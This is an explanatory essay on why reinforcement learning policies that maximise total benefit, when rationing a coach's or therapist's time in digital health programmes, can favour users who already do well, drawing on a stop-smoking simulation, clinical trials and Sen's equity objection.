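# Why reinforcement learning that maximises total benefit can favour users who already do well

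## What is being allocated, and how does a learned policy decide?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, observes the results, and gradually learns which actions make some number as large as possible. In digital health, researchers have begun to use it to allocate limited human support, for example to decide which patient gets a therapist's call this week or which smoker gets a message from a coach. The number being maximised is typically the total benefit to all users, regardless of who receives it. The program may therefore give most of the help to people who were already doing well, or to people who were doing badly, depending on facts about the people and choices the designers made.

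*Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback* (Albers, Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes, as a potential live application, an imaginary stop-smoking programme with 166 places. A chatbot talks to everyone and sets small exercises, such as writing down one's reasons for quitting. One human coach can add a personal message between sessions. Each message takes about six minutes to write, so the coach manages around 58 a day, enough for about 35% of the people in the programme. The other 108 get only the chatbot. The data on how people respond to messages come from a real experiment with smokers and vapers. "Feedback" in the title means the coach's messages, not the human ratings that developers use to train language models.

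### State, action, reward, policy

The program describes each person by a *state*, a short summary of their current situation. In the stop-smoking case, the state comes from three answers the person gives the chatbot: how important they think it is to prepare for quitting, how confident they are that they can, and how they would view a message from a human coach. The *action* is what the program can do about that person today, which here is either to send a message or not.

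After the action, the program computes a *reward*, a number based on what the user then does or reports. Albers and colleagues asked people how much effort they had put into their last exercise, from 0 to 10, and rescaled the answer to run from 0 to 1. The program therefore maximises reported effort rather than the number of people who stop smoking, on the assumption that effort now helps with quitting later.

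People also change between rounds, and the probabilities of these changes, called *transition probabilities*, can depend on whether they received help. A message might raise someone's confidence, so that they work harder for several sessions. But Albers and colleagues cite the worry that highly motivated people may see human support as controlling or as a sign that others doubt their competence, and adhere less in future.

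A *policy* is the rule that gives, for every state a user can be in, whether that user receives help. To compare policies, a designer needs a single score for each, and the usual one is the expected discounted reward:

E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + … ]

R₁ is the total reward of all users in the first round, R₂ the total in the second, and so on. E means the average over all chance outcomes if the program follows this policy. The Greek letter γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Albers and colleagues set it to 0.85, so a reward one round away counts for 85% of its full value, one five rounds away for about 44%, and one ten rounds away for about 20%. The preferred policy is the one with the highest average total across all users and rounds, with later rounds counted for less.

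We can value a single action in the same way. The value of helping someone in a given state is the reward expected now, plus γ times the expected value of the person's next state, assuming the program acts as well as it can from then on. This is called a Q-value, written Q(state, action).

Some invented numbers show why the second part matters. Suppose a discouraged user earns a reward of 0.4 this round whether or not a message arrives. Without a message, the chance that this user is engaged by the next round is 20%; with one, it is 40%. Suppose also that from the next round onwards an engaged user can expect 4.4 in discounted reward, and a discouraged one 3.8. Then:

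No message: 0.4 + 0.85 × (0.2 × 4.4 + 0.8 × 3.8) ≈ 3.73

Message: 0.4 + 0.85 × (0.4 × 4.4 + 0.6 × 3.8) ≈ 3.83

Sending the message doesn't increase today's reward, but it is still the better action because it makes a good outcome tomorrow more likely. A program that chose actions only by their immediate reward would have no reason to send it.

### Where scarcity comes in

Nothing so far stops the policy from messaging everyone who would benefit even slightly. Designers account for the coach's limited time in one of two ways.

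One approach is to fix the number of people who get help each round. The standard model for this is the *restless bandit*, which Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, apply to problems such as tuberculosis treatment and maternal care. There are N people, each in a good or a bad state, and the planner can help k of them each round. The total reward depends on how many are in the good state. The model is called a bandit after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, with each person in the place of a machine, and it is restless because people's states keep changing whether or not they are helped. In Li and Varakantham's version, the planner observes a person's state only when it helps them. For everyone else, it calculates the probability that they are in the good state from their last observed state and how long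 ago it was observed.

There are too many possible groups of 58 people out of 166 to check them all, so most methods score people one at a time. A person's *Whittle index* is the smallest hypothetical subsidy, paid to the program each time it leaves them alone, that would make leaving them alone as good as helping them. A high index means that passing over this person would greatly reduce future reward. The planner computes everyone's index and helps the k people with the highest. The method relies on indexability, which means that raising the subsidy never turns a person from one to leave alone back into one to help.

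The other way is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the program gives help. Albers and colleagues do this for messages, and choose the penalty so that about 35% of people receive a message. That required a penalty of 0.07 on their scale from 0 to 1. In the invented example, the message would still be worth sending with a penalty of 0.07, but not with a penalty of 0.2.

The two approaches are similar, because a subsidy for leaving someone alone has much the same effect as a price on helping them. But a fixed k limits the number of messages in every round, while a price keeps them within the coach's capacity only on average, so on some days the coach will have more messages to write than time allows. Both approaches still prioritise people by how much difference the help would make.

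### Baseline and gain

A person's *baseline* is how well they would do without help. Their *gain*, which statisticians call the treatment effect, is how much better they do with help than without it. People often confuse the two in everyday talk about who "needs" help, but most of what follows depends on the distinction.

Albers and colleagues open with two clients, Alice, who is doing very well and would benefit most from a message, and Bob, who is struggling and would benefit less. With made-up numbers, suppose Alice's effort score would be 6 without a message and 8 with one, a gain of 2, and Bob's would be 2 without and 3 with, a gain of 1. The coach has time for one message. If it goes to Alice, the total is 8 + 2 = 10, and if it goes to Bob, the total is 6 + 3 = 9. A policy that maximises the total picks Alice, and the gap between their scores grows from 4 points to 6.

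If Bob's score with a message were 5 instead, a gain of 3, and everything else stayed the same, helping Bob would give a total of 6 + 5 = 11. That beats 10, so the same policy would pick Bob, and the gap would fall to 1. After one message, the total is always the sum of everyone's baselines plus the gain of whoever got the message. The baselines are the same whoever that is, so the choice depends only on the gains. The policy would make the same choice if Bob started at 0 instead of 2, as long as his gain was the same.

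A program can instead ration support by how people are expected to do without it. Ross, Shankar and Qiu (2025), in *Adaptive vs monthly support for weight-loss maintenance*, tested telephone support that begins when an algorithm estimates that a person is at high risk of regaining weight. The algorithm predicts how the person will do without a call. It doesn't estimate how much a call would change that, so a person at high risk may or may not benefit from one.

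The *total-benefit objective*, also called utilitarian, counts each unit of gain equally, whoever receives it. Other objectives, built on what economists call welfare functions, can give more weight to the worst-off, meaning the people with the lowest baseline. The question is who gets help when a program maximises only the total benefit, whether the gap between the best-off and the worst-off widens, and whether it keeps widening after one round's help changes the baselines for the next.

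Help can be distributed unevenly. Li and Varakantham simulated 100 people, 10 of whom received help in each of 1,000 rounds, so an even split would have given each person 100 turns. Under the Whittle index rule, almost half the people never received help, while about 30% received it more than 50 times. The counts don't show whether the people left out were the ones doing badly.

### Programs that have rationed human time

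Several teams have tried this with real patients. John Piette's group at the University of Michigan worked with veterans who had chronic back pain. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment aimed at thoughts and habits, helps with such pain. But only half of the patients in the US veterans' health system have access to a therapist trained in it, according to the trial's protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*. Some patients who get the therapy improve after a few sessions, while others need many more.

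The trial randomised 278 patients. One group was offered the standard ten weekly 45-minute calls with a therapist. For the other group, a reinforcement learning program recommended a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from the therapist each week, and it learned from patients' daily reports, including pedometer counts. The results were published in 2022 (abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News). Disability scores in the program's group were no worse than under standard therapy at three and six months. At six months, 37% of the program's patients had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of those in standard therapy, and the program had used less than half the therapist time. These group results don't show which patients got the long calls.

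In the press release that accompanied the abstract, Piette described the program's purpose in two ways, saying it can give each person "as much attention as they need" and can "target those services where they can help the most". Allocating by need, as in the first description, can favour different people from allocating by gain, as in the second. The example of Alice and Bob shows how.

Evan Forman's group at Drexel University took a similar approach to weight-loss coaching. In a pilot, 52 people spent a month in a face-to-face group and then three months with remote support twice a week. Some got a ten-minute phone call every time. For the rest, an algorithm chose between calls, text exchanges and automated messages, based on how people had responded to each before. One version of the algorithm had to fit a whole group's support into a fixed amount of coaching time, so more time for one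 person left less for the others. Weight loss over those three months was between 4.4% and 4.6% in all three arms, and the algorithms used about 40% of the coaching hours. With so few people in each arm, a modest difference could easily have been missed. A year-long trial, planned for 336 people, is meant to settle whether the approaches differ. CenterWatch's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Delivery of Weight Loss Treatment* listed it in August 2024 as active and closed to recruitment.

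Neither group uses quite the full planning described above. Albers and colleagues point out that Piette's algorithms tend not to account for people's future states, and Forman's tend not to account for their current states.

Software may ease scarcity in some places. Halsey, in *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial*, reports on a 2025 trial that compared human coaches with a diabetes-prevention programme run entirely by AI. After a year, 31.7% of the people referred to the AI and 31.9% of those referred to human coaching met the benchmarks for reduced risk. There is much less to ration where software does as well as a coach, but the allocation problem remains wherever a human adds something the software lacks.

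Piette's second program, described in *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (2023), comes closest to the question of distribution. The study followed 228 emergency-department patients who had pain and had recently misused opioid painkillers. Each week for twelve weeks, the program chose a short automated call, a longer automated call or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor for each patient. It used a contextual bandit, a simpler method that predicts the reward of each option from a person's current state without planning through later states. The reward was a weekly risk score based on patients' own reports, and when a live call and an automated one were predicted to work equally well, the program picked the automated one. Live calls fell from 33.5% of sessions in the program's first five weeks to 16.4% after 125 weeks.

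Patients with the lowest baseline risk did not get live calls more often than the others. Live calls made up 21% of their sessions, compared with 23% for the middle group and 21% for the highest-risk group. Risk scores improved most in the highest-risk group, from an estimated 2.3 when the program began to 1.3 after 120 weeks, on a scale where 1 is best and 7 is worst. The other groups had little room to improve, since about 81% of weekly scores across all patients were already at 1.

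This is limited evidence that a total-benefit objective need not favour the better-off. The analysis covers only patients who got the program, over a period that included the pandemic, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. The shares of live calls also pool every week of the study, including the early weeks, when the program chose among the three options with equal probability for every patient. Those weeks would tend to mask any bias it later learned in who got live calls.

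## Why can maximising total benefit favour people who already do well?

In the opioid study, risk scores improved most among the patients at highest risk. In the example of Alice and Bob, the message went to Alice, who was already ahead. Maximising total benefit can produce either result, depending on how participants' gains vary with their baseline.

### Why the baseline drops out

What held for Alice, Bob and a single message holds for any number of people and any rule for choosing who gets help, if we count a gain as negative where help does harm:

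total = sum of everyone's baselines + sum of the gains of those who get help

Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, write the same thing as an average over a population: E[Y₀] + E[π(Z) × gain(Z)]. Y₀ is a person's baseline, Z is what the planner knows about the person, and π(Z) is 1 if the rule helps people like that and 0 if it doesn't. Because π appears only in the second term, the choice of rule can't change the average baseline.

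*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) expresses the average outcome as the average baseline, plus the share of people who get help times the average gain among them. If the budget fixes that share, the planner can raise the average outcome only by choosing people with a higher average gain.

The rule that maximises total benefit therefore selects the people who gain the most. Suppose a rule helps someone who would gain 0.6 and passes over someone who would gain 1.0. Helping the second person instead would raise the total by 0.4, whatever their baselines are, so the original rule didn't maximise the total.

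This assumes that helping one person doesn't affect how anyone else does, and that helping each person takes the same amount of time. If some people need a 45-minute call and others a 15-minute one, the planner should instead rank people by gain per minute (ignoring any leftover minutes too short for another call), which still doesn't take their baseline into account.

### An example with three people

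Albers and colleagues also describe a third client, Charlie, who would like a message from the coach but would mainly find it distracting. In a new set of invented scores, Alice would score 7 for effort without a message, Charlie 5 and Bob 3. A message would add 1.0 to Alice's score and 0.6 to Bob's, and take 0.2 off Charlie's. The coach has time for one message.

| Who gets the message | Alice | Charlie | Bob | Total | Gap between Alice and Bob |
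|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| Alice | 8 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 5 |
| Charlie | 7 | 4.8 | 3 | 14.8 | 4 |
| Bob | 7 | 5 | 3.6 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

Giving Alice the message produces the highest total, but it also widens the gap. If her gain were 0.3 instead of 1.0, with her baseline still at 7 and everything else unchanged, helping her would give a total of 15.3. Helping Bob would still give 15.6, so he would get the message.

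Being able to send more messages doesn't necessarily close the gap. With the original gains and two messages to send, Alice and Bob would get one each and finish on 8 and 3.6. Bob does better than he would without help, but the gap is 4.4, wider than if the coach had messaged nobody. The coach wouldn't send a third message, because it could only lower Charlie's score.

### When gain rises with baseline, and when it falls

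Maximising total benefit favours users who already do well only when they also tend to gain more. It favours the worst-off when gains shrink as users' starting level rises, even though it gives the worst-off no special weight.

One reason people who already do well might gain less from help is that the outcome has a ceiling. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) models help as equally effective for everyone, but caps each person's welfare at 1. If help is worth 0.2, a person at 0.95 can gain only 0.05, while people at 0.7 and 0.1 both gain the full 0.2. Maximising total benefit therefore gives lower priority to people near the ceiling, but it doesn't favour the person at 0.1 over the person at 0.7.

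Sometimes the people who start out worse gain more. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) found in two studies that their tutoring program most helped the pupils who had scored lowest on a test beforehand. In the five randomised trials that Sharma and Wilder analysed, people with worse baselines seemed to gain more on average in most domains, though with a lot of variation.

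Gain could also be largest for people in the middle, if those at the top have no room to improve and those at the bottom cannot use the help. The program would then pass over both groups.

### What ties gain to doing well

Some kinds of help take skill or confidence to use. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical diabetes programme with too few blood-sugar monitors. One group of patients is comfortable with technology, and their blood sugar falls quickly once they have a monitor. A second group responds less and needs monitors for about twice as long to reach a healthy state. If patients in the first group each need a monitor for one month and those in the second need one for two, twelve months of monitor use could bring twelve patients in the first group to a healthy state, or six in the second. An algorithm that maximises total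 benefit therefore sends the monitors to the first group.

A third group in the example dislikes technology but is motivated enough to improve and do well without help. These people gain nothing from help, so they don't get monitors either. People with the skill to benefit from help don't always have a high baseline. Maximising total benefit favours the better-off when the two go together, as they might if confidence helps people both to do the exercises on their own and to act on a coach's advice.

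The choice of reward can also make people who already do well appear to benefit more from help. The stop-smoking program maximises reported effort. Suppose a message persuades someone to see a doctor about nicotine patches, and they skip the chatbot's exercise. They may be closer to quitting, but their score won't include that progress. Someone who does every exercise and reports back each time has more chances to register a gain. If people who are struggling use the app least, the program will underestimate how much help benefits them. When Albers and colleagues based the reward on how likely people said they were to return, instead of on effort, the program sent messages in fewer states, and in different ones.

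An engagement score can work the other way too. A person who already reports 9 out of 10 can add only one more point.

### How much staying in the programme is worth

A program that plans ahead also counts what happens in later rounds, and people who drop out contribute nothing to those. Suppose a message produces the same gain in every round for as long as the person stays, and that their chance of staying from one round to the next is p. With a discount factor of 0.85, each unit of gain is worth 1 this round. It is worth 0.85p in the next, because the program discounts it by 0.85 and there is only a probability p that the person is still there. The round after that is worth (0.85p)², and so on:

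1 + 0.85p + (0.85p)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.85p)

This comes to 4.26 times the immediate gain for someone with a 90% chance of staying each round, and 1.74 times for someone with a 50% chance. The person more likely to leave would need an immediate gain almost two and a half times as large to get the same priority. If people who are doing well are also more likely to stay, the program will tend to favour them even when a message does everyone the same amount of good today.

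The size of this effect depends on the discount factor, which the designer chooses. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.85, the person likely to leave would need a gain only about 1.4 times as large as the other person's. With a factor of 0, only the current round counts, so whether a person stays makes no difference.

The baseline can also matter when a message affects whether someone stays. Suppose Alice and Bob are both about to quit the programme, and a message would persuade either of them to stay. Alice would then earn a reward of 0.7 a round and Bob 0.3, each with a 90% chance of staying from one round to the next. Keeping Alice is worth 0.7 × 4.26, or about 2.98, and keeping Bob is worth about 1.28. The program still ranks them by gain, but the gain now includes all the reward they would earn by staying, so a higher baseline means a larger gain. If only Bob were thinking of leaving,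 a message to Alice would gain nothing from retention, because she would stay anyway.

*A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (2026) uses simulations to compare a rule that ranks patients by immediate gain with the Whittle index, which also plans ahead by considering whether patients will keep to their treatment. When the planner could help 5% of patients at a time, the index earned between 13% and 21% more reward on average. When the planner could help 20%, the advantage was about 5% or 6%. The two rules came closer together when the patients whose adherence lasted longest also earned the larger reward, which suggests that the index was already giving those patients more priority.

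### Just below the cut-off

The Whittle index appeared earlier as a subsidy for leaving someone alone. Killian and colleagues define it the other way round, as a charge for helping. It is the charge at which helping and not helping are equally good:

Q(state, help) − charge = Q(state, no help)

In the earlier example of the discouraged user, sending a message was worth about 3.83 and not sending one about 3.73. A charge of 0.10 for sending would make the two options equal in value. This figure only approximates the index, because the full definition also applies the same charge in every later round, which changes the value of the states the user might move to.

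People therefore have a high index if they need help to do well, but not much of it. Suppose the coach can send 58 messages, and the people ranked 58th and 59th have indices of 0.101 and 0.100. The 58th person gets a message and the 59th doesn't, although a message to the 59th would do almost as much good. The same thing happens the next day unless the 59th person's state changes in a way that raises their index, or someone above them moves down.

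*Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that assumes help is good for everybody. Even so, index rules tend to give all the help to a small group and ignore the rest, who would benefit, but by less than the people chosen. This fits Li and Varakantham's simulation, in which almost half the people never received help.

There is little reason to expect a better optimiser of the same total to spread help more evenly than the index rule, which scores people one at a time. The rule is a heuristic, and *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as generally suboptimal. But under certain technical conditions it approaches the best possible total as the number of people grows. Killian and colleagues point out that leaving the slightly less efficient person with nothing may be exactly what a strict utilitarian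 should do.

### Sen's objection

Economists debated this well before anyone wrote such programs. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Amartya Sen objected that maximising total welfare gives less to people who are worse at turning resources into welfare. He proposed the *weak equity axiom*. Under this axiom, if one person is worse off than another whenever the two have the same income, that person should get more when a fixed sum is divided between them. In *Rawls versus Bentham* (1974), Sen relaxed this to require only that the person get no less.

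Matsuyama's *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom* illustrates the conflict with a disabled person who gets half as much welfare as someone else from any given income. As a numerical example, suppose 100 pounds is to be divided between them. The other person's welfare is the square root of their income, so each extra pound adds less welfare than the one before, and the disabled person's welfare is half of what the other person would get from the same income.

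| Disabled person's income | Other person's income | Disabled person's welfare | Other person's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.54 | 7.07 | 10.61 |
| 20 | 80 | 2.24 | 8.94 | 11.18 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |

The total is highest when the disabled person gets 20 pounds and the other person gets 80. Equal welfare would need exactly the reverse.

Sen's 1974 proof holds for any welfare curve of this general shape. When the total is at its highest, an extra pound must do both people the same amount of good, or we could raise the total by moving money to the person who would benefit more. At equal incomes, an extra pound does the disabled person less good. Maximising the total therefore means moving money to the other person until an extra pound would help both equally, which leaves the disabled person with less money.

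Sen's objection in *Equality of What?* (1979) applies only to people who are worse off and also gain less, as Bob is and does. If a disabled person gains more from extra money than others do, maximising the total gives them more. Sen also accepted the criticism that the axiom demands more than his objection needs. Disadvantage doesn't have to override everything else, because anyone who gives it *some* weight apart from the size of the gain already disagrees with maximising the sum.

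The outcome can be harsher for Bob than for the disabled person in Sen's problem. Money can be divided, and the first few pounds do a lot of good, so the disabled person still gets 20 pounds. The coach can't divide a message, so Bob gets nothing if he would gain less from it than Alice.

### How utilitarians reply

One reply is that the sum is fair because it counts everyone's gains equally. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that the philosopher John Rawls's *maximin* principle, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does, discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone who happens to be healthy, talented or well-to-do. On this view, giving Bob the message would treat a benefit to Alice as less important merely because she is doing well.

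This is a strong objection to maximin but a weaker one to Sen, who also thought maximin was incomplete. He argued in his 1974 paper that utilitarianism is based only on differences in welfare and maximin only on levels, while people making these judgements usually care about both. Here, the differences are users' gains and the levels are their baselines.

Another reply is based on what people would choose before they knew their own position. In *The Equality Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) imagine Abel and Beth choosing between a guaranteed 45 units of well-being each and a coin toss that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. The toss gives each of them 50 on average, so both could rationally prefer it, even though it is certain to leave them unequal. Similarly, someone with an equal chance of being Alice, Charlie or Bob would expect a score of 5.33 if the message goes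 to Alice and 5.2 if it goes to Bob.

But Bob is already struggling when the program makes its decision, so he isn't facing a coin toss. The program may pass him over because he is struggling. Sen doubted that what people would choose if they didn't know their situations could settle what is right once they do.

Utilitarians can also point out that caring about the gap for its own sake has odd results. In the three-person example, sending no messages leaves a gap of 4, while helping Alice widens it to 5. If only the gap mattered, helping nobody would be better than helping Alice, even though it does Bob no good. Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection*. It doesn't apply to someone who wants to help Bob because he is badly off, rather than because he is behind Alice.

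The best-known reply is that utilitarians already have a reason to favour the worse-off, because most goods do less for people who have plenty of them. In Cato Unbound's *Why Care About Equality?* (2006), a rich person can lose $1,000 without noticing any change in their welfare, while a poor person would benefit from the same sum. These *diminishing returns* don't guarantee equality. In Sen's problem, they apply to both people, but the disabled person still gets less. If everyone turned income into welfare in the same way, dividing a fixed sum to maximise total welfare would make people equal, but Sen regarded that equality as an accident.

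Goods such as money have diminishing returns, but well-being itself doesn't, because a unit of well-being is by definition worth the same to whoever receives it. *The Equality Objection* suggests that people confuse the two, which would explain why unequal distributions of well-being look worse than they are. One of its examples compares 1,000 people at a well-being of 45 with 500 at 80 and 500 at 20. The unequal option is less obviously wrong when these levels are converted into money. With a standard estimate of how quickly money loses value as people get more of it, the choice is roughly between $13,500 for everyone and $50,000 for half with $10,000 for the rest.

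For a program that allocates help, it matters whether the reward is more like money or more like well-being. Effort scores are surely closer to money. They are useful for quitting, and an extra point may not be equally useful to everyone. Suppose the message would raise Alice's effort from 7 to 8 and her chance of quitting by two percentage points, and would raise Bob's effort from 3 to 3.6 and his chance of quitting by four points. A program that maximises total effort would still send the message to Alice, although a utilitarian who cared about quitting would send it to Bob.

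## What happened when this was studied in a programme for quitting smoking?

Albers and colleagues tested how smokers and vapers respond to a coach's messages, then used the results to simulate who would get messages if there weren't enough for everyone. They concluded that a program maximising total effort gives priority to people who are already doing well and want feedback. This is roughly right when about 35% of people can get a message, the budget they studied most closely. When fewer people can get one, the program favours those who feel confident but don't think preparing to quit is very important, and it is less clear that these people are doing well.

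### The experiment

The researchers recruited daily smokers and vapers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All of them were thinking about quitting or preparing to. In February and March 2024, they had up to five sessions with a chatbot called Kai, about three days apart. In each session, Kai randomly assigned them one of 37 short activities, such as a breathing exercise or keeping a record of when they smoked.

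After each of the first four sessions, every participant had a 20% chance of getting a message from one of two coaches, both master's students in psychology. The coach could see the person's answers and their account of the last activity, and wrote some feedback, an argument, and a suggestion or some encouragement. The researchers randomised again after each session, which is called a *micro-randomised* design. If the coaches had chosen whom to write to, they might have picked the keenest people, which would have made the messages look more effective than they were.

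Of the 852 people who started the first session, 500 finished all five. The analysis uses 2,326 samples from 679 people. Each sample covers two consecutive sessions and records the person's state, whether they received a message between the sessions, how much effort they put into the activity, and their state afterwards. In 465 samples, the person received a message.

### What the messages did

The researchers estimated the effect of messages in three ways. Each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, according to their statistical models.

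| Comparison | Effect on effort (scale 0 to 10) | Effect on stated likelihood of returning (scale −5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A message since the last session | 0.08 (−0.13 to 0.29) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.22) |
| Any message so far | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.29 (0.08 to 0.50) |
| Each further message | 0.14 (−0.21 to 0.50) | 0.06 (−0.24 to 0.37) |

A message made little or no difference to the activity right after it. But people who had received a message at some point put in 0.39 points more effort than people who hadn't, a small effect (d = 0.25). There was only weak evidence that a second or third message added anything. Albers and colleagues suggest that one check-in from a human may be most of what people need, which would make it easier for a coach to reach more people.

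The delayed effect is less certain than its narrow range suggests. With a 20% chance of a message each time, the share of people who have had at least one rises from 20% by the second session to 59% by the fifth, so people who have had a message tend to be further into the programme. The statistical model allows for lasting differences between people, but the article doesn't describe any adjustment for session number. If people put in more effort as they went along, the estimated delayed effect would include some of that increase.

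The article's abstract also reports that messages increased retention. This refers to a rise in how likely people said they would have been to come back if nobody had paid them. Actual attendance barely differed. After the first session, 87.3% of those who got a message returned and answered at least one question about their state, compared with 86.1% of those who didn't.

The people without messages also knew that a coach might write to them. On activities the researchers had used before, people who never got a message reported an average effort of 5.83, compared with 5.60 in two earlier studies with no human coach. The difference is small and could have other causes. But if knowing that a message might come motivates people, the experiment underestimates what having a coach adds.

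### Twelve states and an uneven reward

The researchers considered six features for describing a person's state, including energy and the difficulty of the activity. They kept the three that most affected the estimated Q-values: the importance of preparing to quit, confidence, and appreciation of messages. Importance has three levels (low, medium and high) and the other two have two each, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states.

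The label "low" appreciation is misleading. The researchers split the answers at the median, which was 6 on a scale from −10 to 10, so they grouped someone who answered 5, and clearly wanted a message, with anyone who would have hated getting one. Probably few participants would have hated it, since people who dislike the idea of a human coach may not have joined or may have left early.

The reward comes from reported effort, but the conversion isn't a straight line. Albers and colleagues gave the average effort of 5.74 a reward of 0.5, and spaced the rewards evenly on each side:

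below average: reward = effort / (2 × 5.74)

above average: reward = 1 − (10 − effort) / (2 × (10 − 5.74))

The effort scale has 5.74 points below the average and 4.26 above it, and each side covers half the reward range. An extra point of effort adds about 0.087 to the reward for someone below the average and 0.117 for someone above it, or 35% more. Suppose a message would raise Alice's effort from 7 to 8 and Bob's from 3 to 4. The program would favour Alice because her one-point gain would earn more reward than Bob's. If the researchers had divided effort by ten instead, both gains would have earned the same reward.

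This is the reverse of the diminishing returns that utilitarians usually rely on to help the worse-off. Its effect on the results is unclear, and measuring it would require recomputing the policies with a straight-line reward.

The penalty of 0.07 that limits messages to about 35% of people is on the same scale. If all the benefit of a message came immediately, the message would have to add about 0.6 points of effort to be worth sending to someone above the average, or 0.8 points for someone below it.

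### Who still gets a message when there are fewer to send

The researchers first simulated a coach with unlimited time. After 100 rounds, average effort was 6.32 if nobody got messages, 6.68 if people got them half the time, and 6.97 if everyone always got them. The best policy reached 7.08 by withholding messages from people in two states. In both, people thought preparing to quit was very important, but either their confidence or their appreciation of messages was low. This fits the worry that motivated people may take human support as a sign that someone doubts them.

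They then raised the penalty step by step, which shows where messages are worth most.

| Penalty per message | States that get messages, out of 12 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Two states with high importance get none |
| 0.03 | 8 | |
| 0.055 | 6 | |
| 0.07 | 5 | People high on all three features still get messages |
| 0.09 | 4 | People high on all three features no longer do |
| 0.102 | 2 | Only states with high confidence and low or medium importance remain |
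| 0.12 | 1 | |
| 0.18 | 0 | Nobody gets a message |

Up to a penalty of 0.07, the coach could drop about half the messages without much loss of effort. Raising the penalty from 0.07 to 0.09 clearly reduced effort, because people with high importance, high confidence and high appreciation stopped getting messages. A message to one of these people stops being worth sending somewhere between those two penalties, so it isn't unusually valuable. The fall in effort is probably large because many people are in that state or move into it.

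### Were these people already doing well?

People who are high on all three features exactly fit the description "already doing well and want feedback". They get messages at the 35% budget but not at a slightly tighter one, so the main finding depends partly on how much time the coach has. If a manager cut the coach's hours, the program would send fewer messages, and to a different kind of person.

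The people who keep their messages longest are confident that they can prepare for quitting but don't think preparing is especially important. Albers and colleagues suggest that a message helps them by making preparation seem more important. A message can't raise that importance much for someone who already rates it very high, and someone who lacks confidence may need more than a message.

Confident but unconvinced people are doing well if we measure confidence, but less well if we measure motivation. We can't determine their baseline effort from either measure.

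The finding about confidence is clearer. Four of the twelve states combine high confidence with low or medium importance, and four states still get messages at a penalty of 0.09. If these are the same four, everyone who gets a message at the 35% budget is in the more confident half, and people who doubt they can prepare for quitting get no messages, however important they think it is. Two of those four states have low appreciation, so the program doesn't simply follow people's wishes either.

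However, someone who lacks confidence this week may be more confident next week and get a message then. The simulations compare the shares of messages that go to different groups, so they don't show how many people go through the whole programme without getting any.

The choice of features also limits whom a program can favour. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Determine When to Provide Human Support*, a bachelor's thesis by Li (2024) from the same university, describes a model that uses only confidence and appreciation as features. In simulation, the model increased both effort and the likelihood of returning. But it couldn't have singled out confident people who think preparing is unimportant, because importance wasn't one of its features.

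### Rewarding other aims as well

Albers and colleagues next asked what would happen if the program had aims besides effort. They created a reward with five terms by adapting Persad and colleagues' principles for scarce medical treatment and adding respect for people's wishes. Participants also divided 100 points among possible principles, and the last column shows their average weights.

| Term | Who gets priority | Weight from 449 participants |
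|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | People whose effort would rise most because of a message | 30.82% |
| Worst-off first | People who would make the least effort without one | 25.34% |
| Equal treatment | People who have waited longest since their last message | 22.18% |
| Personal priority | People with a higher priority level, for example because of age | 13.04% |
| Autonomy | People who appreciate messages most | 8.62% |

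The first term is the original reward. Each of the other four runs from 0 to 1. The program multiplies each by its weight, adds them up, then subtracts the penalty for sending a message. To keep track of waiting times and priority levels, the researchers added two features with three values each, which increased the number of states from 12 to 108. They assigned the priority levels at random, so the simulation shows that a program can follow such a label but not what would happen with real ages or occupations.

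The researchers compared six policies. One used only the largest-gain term, four combined it with one other term, and the last used all five terms with the participants' weights. Adding a term changes how many people get messages, so they adjusted the penalty each time to bring the share of people who get one back to about 35%. The policies therefore use about the same amount of the coach's time but differ in who gets it.

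The simulation used the 166-place programme described earlier. People could have up to nine sessions, with a 15% chance of dropping out after each, and newcomers took the places of those who left. This gives an average of about five sessions per person.

### Where the messages went

When the programme maximised effort alone, around 80% of messages went to the people who would gain most from them. When it also took appreciation into account, that share fell to about 50%. With each added term, more messages went to the group it was meant to favour, and usually fewer went to another group.

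Appreciation probably had such a large effect, even though participants gave it the smallest weight, because the terms are on different scales. No state gets messages at a penalty of 0.18, so even the most useful message adds less than 0.18 to the effort reward, or less than 0.056 after multiplying by the weight of 0.3082. A message to someone who appreciates it can score up to 1 on the autonomy term, or 0.086 after multiplying by the weight of 0.0862. A designer who used the participants' percentages directly as weights would therefore not give each principle the share of influence that participants intended.

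The sharpest conflict was between helping the worst-off and either maximising gain or respecting people's wishes. When the programme gave priority to people who would make the least effort, far fewer messages went to those who would gain most or who most appreciated them. Giving priority to either of those groups likewise meant fewer messages for people who would make the least effort. Albers and colleagues infer that people who aren't doing well are less likely to want messages and to benefit from them. When gain rises with baseline like this, maximising total benefit favours the better-off.

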